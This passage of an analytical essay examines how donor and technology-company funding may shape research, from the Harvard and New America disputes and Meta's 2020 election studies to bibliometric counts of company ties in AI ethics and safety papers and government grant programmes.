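The allegation by Donovan's lawyers doesn't depend on a direct order from Meta. The head of Whistleblower Aid told Fortune (2023) that the outcome was the same whether Harvard had acted at the company's direction or on its own initiative. That is a fair point about the harm to research, but it makes the allegation much harder to disprove, because if Elmendorf had guessed what donors would like, his correspondence with them might contain nothing incriminating.

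A comparison with other projects would be more informative. Elmendorf said the school's faculty employ a couple of hundred research staff. Harvard could list every project that staff had led in practice since 2018, which ones lacked a faculty leader, and what happened to those. Donovan's case would be much weaker if Harvard closed them all at about the same pace, but the faculty rule would look like a pretext if hers was the only one closed. Records of the search for a faculty leader would also help, especially if the search began before October 2021.

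The Massachusetts attorney general's office said it was reviewing the complaint, while the Department of Education would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Times Higher Education's *Harvard accused of pushing out scholar to please Facebook founder*. In 2024 the Chronicle of Higher Education published an investigation in which several former colleagues and staff disputed Donovan's version of events, according to the encyclopedia entry *Joan Donovan*. Their accounts are evidence against hers because they saw some of the events themselves, although any who still worked at Harvard had a reason not to accuse it.

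Donovan's evidence of donor influence is weaker than Lynn's. Slaughter had expressed her worry about Google's money in writing, and two days after Lynn's statement she told him to leave. Donovan's evidence consists of a sequence of events over almost two years and a private conversation that Harvard interprets differently.

### Why self-censorship is hard to count

Both disputes became public because someone refused to stay quiet. A researcher who drops a project to avoid trouble gives reporters nothing to investigate, so the number of public disputes can fall as self-censorship gets worse. In a hypothetical example, two institutions each have 100 researchers with findings that would annoy a donor, and each punishes 5% of those who publish. If 80 publish at the first institution and 20 at the second, the first has four scandals and 20 unpublished findings, while the second has one scandal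 and 80 unpublished findings.

Even Lynn, the critic who later lost his job, showed some of this quieter caution at New America. Warren had planned to give her speech at the organization's annual conference, but Lynn discouraged this because it might make senior people uncomfortable. She spoke at his event instead, and the public still heard her.

Other cases involved pressure from managers. Steve LeVine, a New America fellow, was working on an exposé of Sakti3, a battery company and potential donor, when its chief executive called Slaughter. The executive raised the possibility of funding New America and complained about LeVine's reporting. Slaughter took the objections to LeVine's editor and later apologized to LeVine.

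Another fellow, Franklin Foer, had written a book attacking large technology companies. New America told him that the panel at his New York launch had to be "balanced", a requirement he had not seen at other fellows' launches. He later heard second-hand that the chief fundraiser had feared a backlash from Google. New America disputes this and points out that it paid for him to write the book and promoted it heavily. Foer later joined the board of Lynn's new organization.

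Cohen found that New America's severance packages, which few departing staff could afford to refuse, included non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements. Slaughter had also proposed that she and Lynn agree on a "common narrative" about the split in which neither side disparaged the other. If Lynn had accepted, the dispute might have looked like an ordinary spin-off.

The Register's *Criticize Google, get fired* (2017) sarcastically suggests that groups which keep receiving Google's money may criticize it less by pure coincidence. But this could be an innocent selection effect, if Google funds groups that already agree with it.

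### Asking researchers directly

After Lynn left, New America's board hired a consultant, Jon Huggett, to interview nearly 40 people affiliated with the organization. Most of the employees felt confident in New America's intellectual independence and did not think a funder had caused Lynn's departure. But one person told him, "We do stifle internal critics: Sometimes we fire them."

These interviews are some evidence against widespread fear of donors, but they can't show how many people softened their work. Huggett was working for the board, most of Lynn's team had left, and people who feared for their jobs had reason to be careful.

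A survey can offer more protection by using a list experiment, in which nobody has to confess. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, such as "I have softened a finding because of a sponsor". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.1, about 20% of respondents have probably softened a finding, but nobody, including the survey team, learns which ones.

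However, this method needs a large sample. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on that 20% would be about 12 percentage points. With 50 in each group, it would be about 39 points, making the estimate useless. Few people evaluate the most advanced AI models, so a survey of them would probably have to ask directly whether a company had requested a change, what the change was, and whether the evaluator made it. The survey should include people who have left the field, and companies would need to release them from any agreement that prevented them from answering.

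### Who gets advance notice

New America responded to the scandal by publishing the amount and purpose of each donation. It decided against an official policy on whether staff should warn donors about unwelcome work, so its researchers still had to guess what their managers expected.

Sweeney's team at Harvard handled the Facebook archive better. A few weeks before the launch, the team let Meta review the documents for security and privacy problems and suggest redactions, but kept the final decision on each one. AI evaluators also need to warn companies about some findings, such as a security flaw criminals could exploit. They could send these warnings to the company's security staff and keep their own fundraisers out of the exchange, unlike at New America, where the chief fundraiser had been asking why Google hadn't heard about a conference.

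## Meta's 2020 election research with academics

In 2020, 17 academics joined Facebook's researchers to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. The academics refused money from the company, which later renamed itself Meta, and the company gave up any right to veto their findings.

Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project for three years. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings, read drafts and emails, and conducted 41 interviews with people working on it. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he reaffirmed his published conclusion that the work was trustworthy but that the academics had only "independence by permission". Meta decided which data they could see and could reject their research designs on certain grounds.

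Facebook said it had invited Wagner to observe, while the research team later wrote that it had appointed him. He was not a paid employee of Meta.

### Who chose the researchers and who held the data

The academics came together through Social Science One, an initiative that helps outside researchers work with companies. Its founders, Gary King and Nate Persily, recommended two professors to Meta, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Stroud and Tucker picked the other 15, partly for their earlier involvement with Social Science One, and Meta could not veto their choices. Wagner said one could still argue that Meta had already vetted people from this network, though some were longtime critics of the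 company.

Facebook (2020) announced the terms that August. The academics would take no pay, and Facebook would not restrict their questions or conclusions. They would register their hypotheses and methods before the studies began. Facebook could review each paper before publication, but only to remove confidential or personal information.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, describes how Meta and the academics worked together. Meta paid for recruiting participants and collecting data, but gave the academics no money, even for student assistants. The academics proposed studies, and Meta's staff reviewed them for legal, privacy and practical problems. Each paper's core authors, all academics, had the final say if the team disagreed.

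Meta's researchers then turned the raw records into tables and ran most of the initial analyses. The academics reviewed the code and inspected samples of the data while a Meta employee shared a screen. Where privacy rules allowed, they could also repeat an analysis on anonymized data inside Meta's secure system.

Refusing Meta's money limited the group's access to data. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which gives them access to the raw data. Wagner told Times Higher Education that the group turned down this option to stay independent, and so never got the raw data.

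### Large changes in the feed, small changes in opinion

The researchers had hoped to publish in mid-2021, but the first four papers appeared on July 27, 2023. Columbia Journalism Review reports that sorting the data took much longer than expected, and that the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol also extended the project.

Three of the papers described experiments lasting about three months, in which the team changed what some volunteers saw and left other volunteers' feeds alone. For the experiment on reshared posts, invitations went to 14.6 million Facebook users, and 193,880 people, or 1.3% of those who saw one, agreed to take part. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, summarizes the results:

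| Change to the feed | Effect on what people saw or knew | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of the usual algorithm | The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, and the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half | None detected |
| No posts that other users had reshared | People saw less political news and knew less about recent events | None detected |
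| About a third fewer posts from politically like-minded sources | People saw less misinformation and fewer uncivil posts | None detected |

The figures in the first row are for Facebook. On Instagram, showing the newest posts first had no statistically significant effect on either kind of post.

The fourth paper was an observational study of the political news links that reached 208 million US adults on Facebook. It found that liberals and conservatives saw largely different news. The separation grew at each step from the links people could have seen, to those that appeared in their feeds, to those they clicked on or shared. Conservative audiences also saw more of the stories that Meta's fact-checkers had rated false. These results were less comfortable for Meta than those of the experiments.

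Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, tested a more drastic change by paying some people $150 to deactivate their account for six weeks before the election and a control group $25 to do so for one week. The main analysis covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. People who deactivated Facebook for six weeks knew less about recent news. They also took part in politics less, mostly because they posted about it and signed petitions online less often.

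Leaving either platform had no significant effect on polarization. One of the measures was affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other one. Leaving Facebook reduced it by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.062. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. A reduction of 0.062 would undo about three years of that growth, which would be a lot for five extra weeks off Facebook. The result is therefore compatible with no effect, but also with one that many people would care about.

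An earlier experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, had found that leaving Facebook reduced polarization over political issues by 0.10 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues suggest that in 2020 people heard about politics everywhere, so leaving one platform mattered less. They also asked about different issues.

### Where Meta could say no

Meta's influence began with the choice of experiments. Some academics wanted to invent new features that might reduce polarization or help people recognize false claims, and Meta refused. The team could therefore test the effects of removing or reordering existing content on Facebook, but not whether a better design would have helped. If none of the permitted changes does much, readers may conclude that changing the platform is pointless, although nobody has tested the more promising changes.

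Meta was also reluctant to let researchers read the text of posts, which some wanted to study for hateful language and coordinated deception. Wagner thought the company was nervous about both privacy and public relations. The project covered only the United States, so it couldn't show what Facebook does in more fragile democracies. Wagner defended this limit because the team already had 17 papers to write and few of its members studied other countries.

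Several of the academics told Columbia Journalism Review that Meta supplied virtually all the data they requested and did not try to influence the research, and Wagner agreed. But researchers only request data they believe they can get. The lead researchers on one paper asked for data on who follows whom, which Meta declined to provide. After *Science* accepted the paper, one of the academics lamented not having this data, and a Meta researcher replied that the paper could have used network data. Another of the project's papers was already using network data of a different kind from what the lead researchers had requested.

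This may have been a misunderstanding, but former Meta employees had told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully and probably wouldn't volunteer more. Wagner saw no such reserve in discussions of methods, where Meta's staff readily offered suggestions and the academics made the final choice. If Meta's staff held anything back, it concerned access to data, where an outsider may not know what to ask for.

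Meta also guided the order of the papers. Its researchers told Wagner that the feed experiments were probably the least likely to find large effects, and they recommended finishing those first. This made scientific sense because the experiments were the easiest to analyse and the most likely to get into a leading journal. The academics agreed, but they could have started with a broad paper on the information people saw on Facebook. The lead author of that paper was an assistant professor who needed it for tenure.

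The order affected what the public heard, even though Meta suppressed nothing that Wagner knew of. By May 2025 the project had published six of its 16 or 17 planned papers. Some of the later work is less flattering to Meta. In a working paper from April 2025, Allcott and colleagues found that people who left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks felt slightly better than people who left for only one. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

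A 2026 paper listed on the *US 2020 Election Study* page of NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics examined networks of accounts that used false identities for political or financial gain. The networks reached at least 37 million Facebook users during the 2020 elections, or 15% of the platform's active US adult users. These papers are good evidence that Meta kept its promise not to block results, but they appeared long after the first four had shaped the debate, and after another presidential election.

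### A control group that changed midway

In the feed experiments, the control group was supposed to show what Facebook normally does. But Meta altered the normal feed while the experiments were running.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, by Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues, criticized the study, led by Andrew Guess, in which people saw the newest posts first. Around the start of November 2020, Meta made 63 "break glass" changes to the news feed to make untrustworthy news about the election less visible, according to University College Dublin, where Grabowicz now works. In March 2021, the feed went back to how it had worked before. According to Courthouse News, the critics estimate that the changes reduced views of misinformation by at least 24%. They object that Guess and colleagues didn't account for this, so readers may have credited Facebook's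 usual algorithm with the effects of an emergency one.

Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed increased the share of untrustworthy content by more than two-thirds, which means the algorithm showed about 40% less of it. A rough calculation suggests how much the emergency changes could have affected this result. Suppose the algorithm showed an average of 60 untrustworthy posts over the whole experiment for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes cut the algorithm's number by 24% for half of that time, its usual number, x, satisfies (x + 0.76x) ÷ 2 = 60. This gives x ≈ 68, so the usual algorithm would have shown about 32% less than the chronological feed, rather than 40%. The emergency changes would need to have cut untrustworthy posts by about 80% to explain the entire difference.

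These figures assume that the changes did not affect the chronological feed, and 24% is the critics' minimum. Still, the calculation suggests that the finding was probably exaggerated but in the right direction.

The problem could also affect the findings on polarization. If the control group saw an unusually clean feed after the election, the comparison might have missed harm caused by the usual algorithm. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the deactivation experiment, because its treatment period ended on November 3, just as the emergency changes began.

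Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That caution is reasonable, but it doesn't tell readers that the ranking system changed during the study. Meta should not have left false claims about voter fraud in people's feeds for the sake of an experiment, and the critics praised it for acting. But it could have given the academics a dated list of the changes to publish with the results. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that Meta should not be the one to decide when, and to whom, it discloses such measures.

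### Clegg's summary

The academics tried to keep their results separate from Meta's publicity. They hired their own public relations team, which refused to meet Meta's. Company executives were not supposed to see the first four papers until a few weeks before publication. Meta wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, before the papers came out, but waited after Stroud and Tucker objected strongly.

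The academics did not control Meta's statement about the research. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg wrote that the experiments added to a growing body of research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". He acknowledged that the questions were "not fully settled".

The word "alone" makes the statement hard to refute if taken literally. Wagner objected that no serious researcher had claimed that social media was the sole cause of polarization. *Science* disputed Clegg's interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal because some of Clegg's claims went beyond both the four papers and the wider research. Brendan Nyhan, one of the academics, drew a more modest conclusion, which Just Security contrasted with Clegg's. He thought the findings suggested that certain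 proposed fixes for social media may be less promising than some people had hoped.

Clegg quoted Wagner's summary of the results but not his verdict on the project's independence. Clegg wrote instead that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Their control over interpretation and writing supports part of this claim. But NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* says that Meta could reject designs on legal, privacy or logistical grounds, and Meta's staff judged what was feasible, so the academics didn't have full operational independence.

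Several news headlines went beyond the evidence in the same way Clegg did. *The Politics of Social Media Research* (Hendrix and Barrett, 2024) quotes one from The Atlantic, "So maybe Facebook didn't ruin politics". After the deactivation study, Meta again said the findings showed "little impact on key political attitudes, beliefs or behaviors". Matthew Gentzkow, who co-led that study, said it could not show whether social media had caused polarization over a decade. Taking one person off Facebook for a few weeks doesn't remove Facebook's influence on the politicians and news outlets that person still hears from.

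Hendrix and Barrett consider Meta's leaked internal documents stronger evidence than the new papers. Some of the documents suggest that Meta's researchers had found ways to reduce polarization and that executives often declined to use them. Hendrix and Barrett had already helped produce a critical report on Facebook in 2021, so they had a position to defend. Documents selected by a whistleblower may also be one-sided. But they cover how Meta ran its platforms over several years, which a three-month experiment can't test.

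### What refusing the money achieved

The academics had one less reason to please Meta because they refused payment, so none of them would lose a salary or a research grant over an unwelcome finding. This probably made it easier for them to object to Clegg's timing and to contradict the company in public. It also meant readers didn't have to wonder whether Meta had paid them, in a field where many researchers' ties to companies may go undisclosed.

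The registered plans and the academics' control over the text probably did more to protect the findings than the fact that the academics were unpaid. An unpaid researcher may still be tempted to soften a result to keep access to rare data, but others can detect changes to a registered analysis. Other researchers can also check some of the work because the University of Michigan's social media archive has released data from the project (ICPSR's *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available* (2023)).

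Refusing money is also easier for some researchers than others. The American academics could use their universities' resources for assistants and a public relations firm. Wagner pointed out that experts in many other places could not afford this. If every such project required unpaid work, wealthy universities would do most of it, and they would mostly study the countries they know best.

Meta still controlled whether there would be another project, because the academics could not run the experiments again without it, however much money they raised elsewhere. The researcher Jonathan Stray reported in Wired that the company said it "does not have plans to allow" another round of election research in 2024. It also planned to close CrowdTangle, a tool outsiders used to track posts on its platforms, that August. Wagner therefore wants outside researchers to have access to the raw data, and company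 researchers to have legal protection when they tell outsiders what the company knows.

An AI evaluator who refuses a developer's fee would still depend on the developer for access. But the evaluator could ask for three contract terms that the Meta project shows are worth having: a published log of every access request and the company's answer, notice of any change to the model or its safeguards during testing, and the right to decide which results to publish first.

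## Counting technology-company money in AI ethics and safety research

Few research projects have an observer like Wagner, who followed Meta's election studies for three years. Researchers who want to measure company funding across AI research have to identify financial ties from public records, and every kind of record has gaps.

| Record | What researchers count | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
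| CVs and personal web pages | Grants, fellowships and jobs over a career | Anything the person left out, and people who post no CV |
| Affiliations on papers | Papers with a company employee among the authors | University authors with company grants |
| Acknowledgements | Papers that thank a company for money | Undisclosed ties, and staff research that thanks no funder |
| Citations | How often other papers cite company-funded work | Whether the work was right, or why people cited it |

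The measured share of papers with company ties can differ threefold depending on whether researchers count author affiliations or funding acknowledgements. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) sorted the affiliations in 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Since 2000, 32% of the papers at ACL, a leading conference, and 35% at another, EMNLP, have had at least one author from a company. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) used acknowledgements and found company funding in only 11% of papers at the same two conferences between 2018 and 2022, although company authors had become more common by then. Many company employees probably acknowledge no funder because their employer pays their salary.

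### Professors with company ties

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, searched the CVs of the tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. They counted a professor as an AI ethics researcher if he or she had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020.

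Direct funding means the professor had won a grant or award from one of the companies. The wider measure, any financial tie, also counts company money for a PhD or postdoctoral post and any past work for one of the companies, including internships and consulting. Both measures cover a whole career, so an old student fellowship counts as much as a current job.

| Professors | Number | Direct funding, where known | Any tie, where known | Any tie, as a share of everyone |
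|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47% |
| AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) | 56% |
| AI ethics | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65% |

The 97% leaves out 16 ethics researchers whose web pages had too little information. Even if none of them had a tie, 65% of the whole group would still have one.

Leaving people out probably raised the percentages, though. A single company award on a sparse web page was enough to count a professor as funded, but professors with sparse pages and no listed award were left out. Suppose 100 professors have had company funding and 100 haven't, and half of each group post full CVs. If half of the funded professors with sparse pages mention an award, the researchers will count 75 funded and 50 unfunded professors, or 60% funded instead of the true 50%. Professors who omit company awards from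 an otherwise full CV lower the figure.

The ethics researchers were no more likely than AI researchers in general to have had direct funding. Companies seem to have funded AI research broadly at these universities, and the count contains no evidence that they singled out the people studying its harms. A larger share of the ethics researchers had some tie to the companies, but only one of the 33 with known records had none, so a few of the missing CVs could change the comparison. Abdalla and Abdalla also caution that these elite universities may not be typical.

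They then reviewed commentary articles published in *Nature* and *Science* after 2015. Of the 17 that dealt with the ethics or social effects of AI, 10 had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to the companies. Ties in these articles may matter more than ties in technical papers because policymakers are more likely to read them. However, 17 articles are too few to estimate the percentage precisely.

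### Ties that papers don't mention

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) counted only recent ties, because a tie from early in a career may have no bearing on a professor's work today. They took 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and checked whether any author had received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked there or published with their employees during the three to five years for which the journals ask authors to declare interests.

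A reader could find a company tie somewhere in 20% of the articles. From public records, the researchers found ties for 49%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had one. (Two of the four researchers belong to a University of Washington centre that has received money from Microsoft, which they disclose.)

The most common tie counted in the 49% was earlier joint research with a company's employees, so the figure is not the share of articles that companies paid for. Some authors may not have thought a former co-author at Google was worth declaring.

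Company ties were also concentrated in a small group. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had one, but those with six or more of these articles almost always did. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. This could mean that company support helps people publish in leading journals, or that companies seek out researchers who already do.

Some of these researchers also edit and review other people's articles. Of the 80 academics who had edited the articles, 34% had ties to the companies, and none of the articles disclosed an editor's tie. Reviewers are usually anonymous, but 82 had agreed to be named, and about 30% of them had recent ties. If every article had two reviewers, each with a 30% chance of a tie, the chance that at least one had a tie would be 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Applying this to the 101 articles with no known tie through an author or editor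 raises the share of all articles with a tie to about 83%. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' own estimate is 80%.

That figure has two limitations. Reviewers who let journals print their names may not be typical, and an article can count as tied to a technology company because one of its reviewers once wrote a paper with someone at Microsoft.

The study's most useful check compared editors' CVs with public records of company funding. Published funding statements and companies' lists of award winners revealed only 14% of the years in which editors had received company money. The true share of articles with company ties isn't necessarily much higher than the measured share, because much of the hidden money may have gone to people with other, visible ties. But it is risky to call a researcher independent just because a database shows no tie.

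### How much other researchers cite company-funded papers

If company funding does bias research, the bias will do more harm in papers that many people rely on. Gnewuch and Ruas therefore studied citations as well as funding. They analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences and identified company funders from the acknowledgements. They counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit, although their paper's title suggests they counted only the largest technology companies.

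The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies were shifting from conferences to their own websites or preprint servers, which don't require peer review. Companies were also cutting costs. The data end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it's unclear from them whether the fall continued. A company can also spend more on research while fewer conference papers acknowledge its funding, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that companies cut back on AI research.

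Gnewuch and Ruas introduce a measure called the Citation Preference Ratio. It compares the citations that a group of papers received with the number it would have received if citations simply followed the number of papers:

Citation Preference Ratio = citations to the group ÷ (all citations × the group's share of papers)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers have company funding, and the 1,000 papers receive 20,000 citations in total. At the average citation rate, the company-funded papers would be expected to receive 20,000 × 0.1 = 2,000 citations. If they receive 3,000, the ratio of actual to expected citations is 1.5, so researchers cite them 50% more than the average paper in the set.

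In the real data, the ratio for company-funded papers rose above 1 in 2021. Unfunded papers had a higher ratio until 2022, even though their median citation count was only 10, compared with 86 for company-funded papers and 44 for papers with other funding. These results are hard to reconcile unless they are based on citations from different sets of papers.

Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. This result is weaker than it looks because the percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers, a calculation that favours small groups. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each. Ten papers with ten citations each have an h-index of 10, so 100% of them would count as high impact. Twenty such papers also have an h-index of 10,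 so the share would fall to 50%, although the papers are equally well cited. The calculation therefore favours the company-funded group, which had 4,801 papers, about a fifth as many as the group with other funding.

They also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and conclude that funding type accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The share of variation that a correlation explains is normally its square, which here is less than 2%.

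Gnewuch and Ruas used outgoing relative citational prominence to see whether company-funded papers mostly cite each other. This is the share of company-funded papers' citations that go to a given group, minus the average of that share across all three funding groups. Suppose 16% of the citations in company-funded papers go to other company-funded papers, compared with 12% in papers with other funding and 11% in unfunded papers. The average is 13%, so the measure is 16 − 13 = 3 percentage points.

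The actual result was 2 points. Company-funded papers favoured each other slightly, but the other two groups favoured their own kind more. On this measure, company-funded research was the least inward-looking of the three, which doesn't fit well with the paper's claim of "greater insularity".

Their last measure is the mean age of citation, the average gap between a paper's publication year and those of the works it cites. A 2022 paper that cites works from 2021, 2019 and 2014 has gaps of 1, 3 and 8 years, so its mean age is 4. The average was 4.79 years for company-funded papers, 4.92 for papers with other funding and just over 5 for unfunded ones. The difference between the first two is only about seven weeks, and researchers on a fast-moving topic will cite recent work regardless of who funds them.

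The wide reach of companies' papers isn't evidence of bias. For example, researchers cite the paper that introduced PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library that Meta created, because they use the software.

### What companies and universities study

Company money could steer AI safety research towards some topics and away from others, as it appears to in medicine. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared the topics that company and university authors chose. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

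Strauss and colleagues used a keyword search and then an OpenAI model to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The model also assigned each paper to one of eight topics based on its title and abstract. The researchers divided credit for each paper among its authors so that a company with one employee among many authors would not get full credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half a paper.

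Companies concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers and users intend. Research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. Overall, about 16% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with safety and reliability, compared with 12% at the universities.

Strauss and colleagues were more worried about what happens once people use AI products. They searched all the generative AI papers for words related to risky uses and effects, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Dividing their counts by each group's total output gives a more detailed picture:

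| Subject | University papers | Share of output | Company papers | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |

Companies published proportionally less than universities on medicine and misinformation, but twice as much on hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Companies may be studying the faults that annoy their customers, and universities may write more about medicine because they have medical schools. But both groups gave equally little attention to persuasion and addiction, where a company's interests conflict most obviously with its users'.

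The universities are a poor stand-in for research without company money. Strauss and colleagues sorted papers by employer, so a Stanford paper with a Google grant counts as a university paper. MIT, Stanford and Berkeley are in both this study and the Abdallas' count of professors, which found that company ties were common. If company money affects which topics researchers study, the university figures include some of that effect, so comparing them with the company figures will understate it.

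The difference in topics also has innocent explanations. Companies can test a model before release, which outsiders often can't do. Strauss and colleagues attribute the focus on alignment partly to a belief that the greatest danger comes from a model acting on its own. People with that belief may join AI companies because of it, and would study alignment wherever they worked.

In an earlier count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) covered safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They found two approaches that academics and non-profits were exploring but none of the companies' papers covered. But published papers may misrepresent a company's priorities. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite a report that the company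 may be holding research back for competitive reasons.

Counting papers by broad topic can also hide where the bias lies. In social media research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that company ties were unusually common in work on misinformation but rare in work on how the platforms themselves operate. Much of the misinformation research consisted of experiments on why people share false headlines, which puts the focus on users. Someone who counted only papers on misinformation might have concluded that the companies were supporting research into their own faults. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether company support changed researchers' interests or went to people who already studied users.

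### Do funded papers reach different conclusions?

These studies measure how many researchers have company ties, how widely others cite their work and what they study. None compares the conclusions of funded and unfunded AI safety papers. Researchers could all have company ties and still report their results honestly, while even a few ties could seriously bias the handful of papers that regulators read.

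People readily infer bias from funding when they dislike the conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that Google once questioned a campaign group's criticism of the company because Oracle, a rival, funded the group. Such suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't replace testing whether the funding influenced the conclusions.

In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), three experts on AI safety and ethics raised concerns about the rigour and neutrality of company research. Another participant thought the safety community was probably prejudiced against traditional academia. These opinions can't establish whether company papers are less accurate.

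A proper comparison would first have to define a favourable conclusion, which is harder in AI safety than in medicine. A finding that a model could help hackers may delay its release, but it also publicises the model's capability. Researchers would do better to code narrow claims, such as whether a named company's safeguard withstood an attack. Two readers could do the coding without seeing the names of authors or funders, as the physicians did with the antipsychotic trials.

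The researchers would also need a better record of ties than a list of employers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) has three authors who work for Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers and governments. They disclose that several of the paper's recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services. A count of affiliations might put Irregular in the same category as OpenAI, but a company that sells testing may want stricter testing than its customers do. The record should therefore include who pays whom, when and for what, as well as any free computing and model access.

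Hidden ties would make the gap between funded and unfunded papers look smaller than it is. If 75% of funded papers and 60% of unfunded ones reached a favourable conclusion, the true gap would be 15 percentage points. In the social media study, about 29 of every 80 articles that looked independent (36%) had a tie. If the same were true of AI safety papers, 65.4% of the papers counted as unfunded would be favourable (0.64 × 60 + 0.36 × 75), and the measured gap would shrink to about 10 points.

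Detecting a gap of 15 points with 80% probability takes roughly 150 papers in each group, and more than twice as many for the blurred gap. After the adjustment for authorship, Strauss and colleagues had only 255 company papers on safety and reliability, spread over eight topics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) has a broader collection, built partly from the papers of 35 laboratories. It includes papers from Anthropic, Google, non-profits and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It could be a good starting point, but someone would have to add how each paper was funded.

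Even a large sample would leave the problem of selection, since companies may fund people who already agree with them. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing the same researchers' work before and after they join a company, which would control for much of the difference between researchers. But people often change jobs because their interests or opinions have changed, and a new employer also gives them new data and colleagues.

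A more practical design would apply Oostrom's method to published papers that test the same versions of several companies' models on the same task. Researchers could check whether Google-funded papers rank Google's model higher than Microsoft-funded papers do. If so, they would still need to determine whether the authors had chosen a test that favored their funder's model or knew how to get the best results from it.

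## Government AI research programmes that take company money

Comparing the conclusions of funded and unfunded papers takes years, because researchers have to write the papers first. A grant programme's rules are public much sooner, and they show where a company could influence the programme.

Two governments have run AI research programmes with company money. From 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon shared the cost of research on fairness in AI. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar fund with no government involved.

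| Programme | Company funders | Size | Who awarded the grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's fairness programme | Amazon | Up to $20 million planned, half from Amazon | NSF |
| Alignment Project | OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | Over £27 million | AI Security Institute |
| AI Safety Fund | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | About $12 million | Meridian Institute, then the Frontier Model Forum |

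The second and third also have money from philanthropists.

### Amazon's part in the fairness programme

NSF and Amazon planned to commit up to $10 million each over three years, according to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. In the first call for proposals, NSF (2019) expected to spend $7.6 million on six to nine projects.

NSF ran the peer review, and Amazon could not take part in it, observe it or see the proposals. Amazon received only totals, such as the number of proposals in each rating category. Once NSF had chosen the projects, it gave Amazon the lead researchers' names and budgets so that the company could pay its share. For project selection, these rules were about as strict as the Health Effects Institute's firewall.

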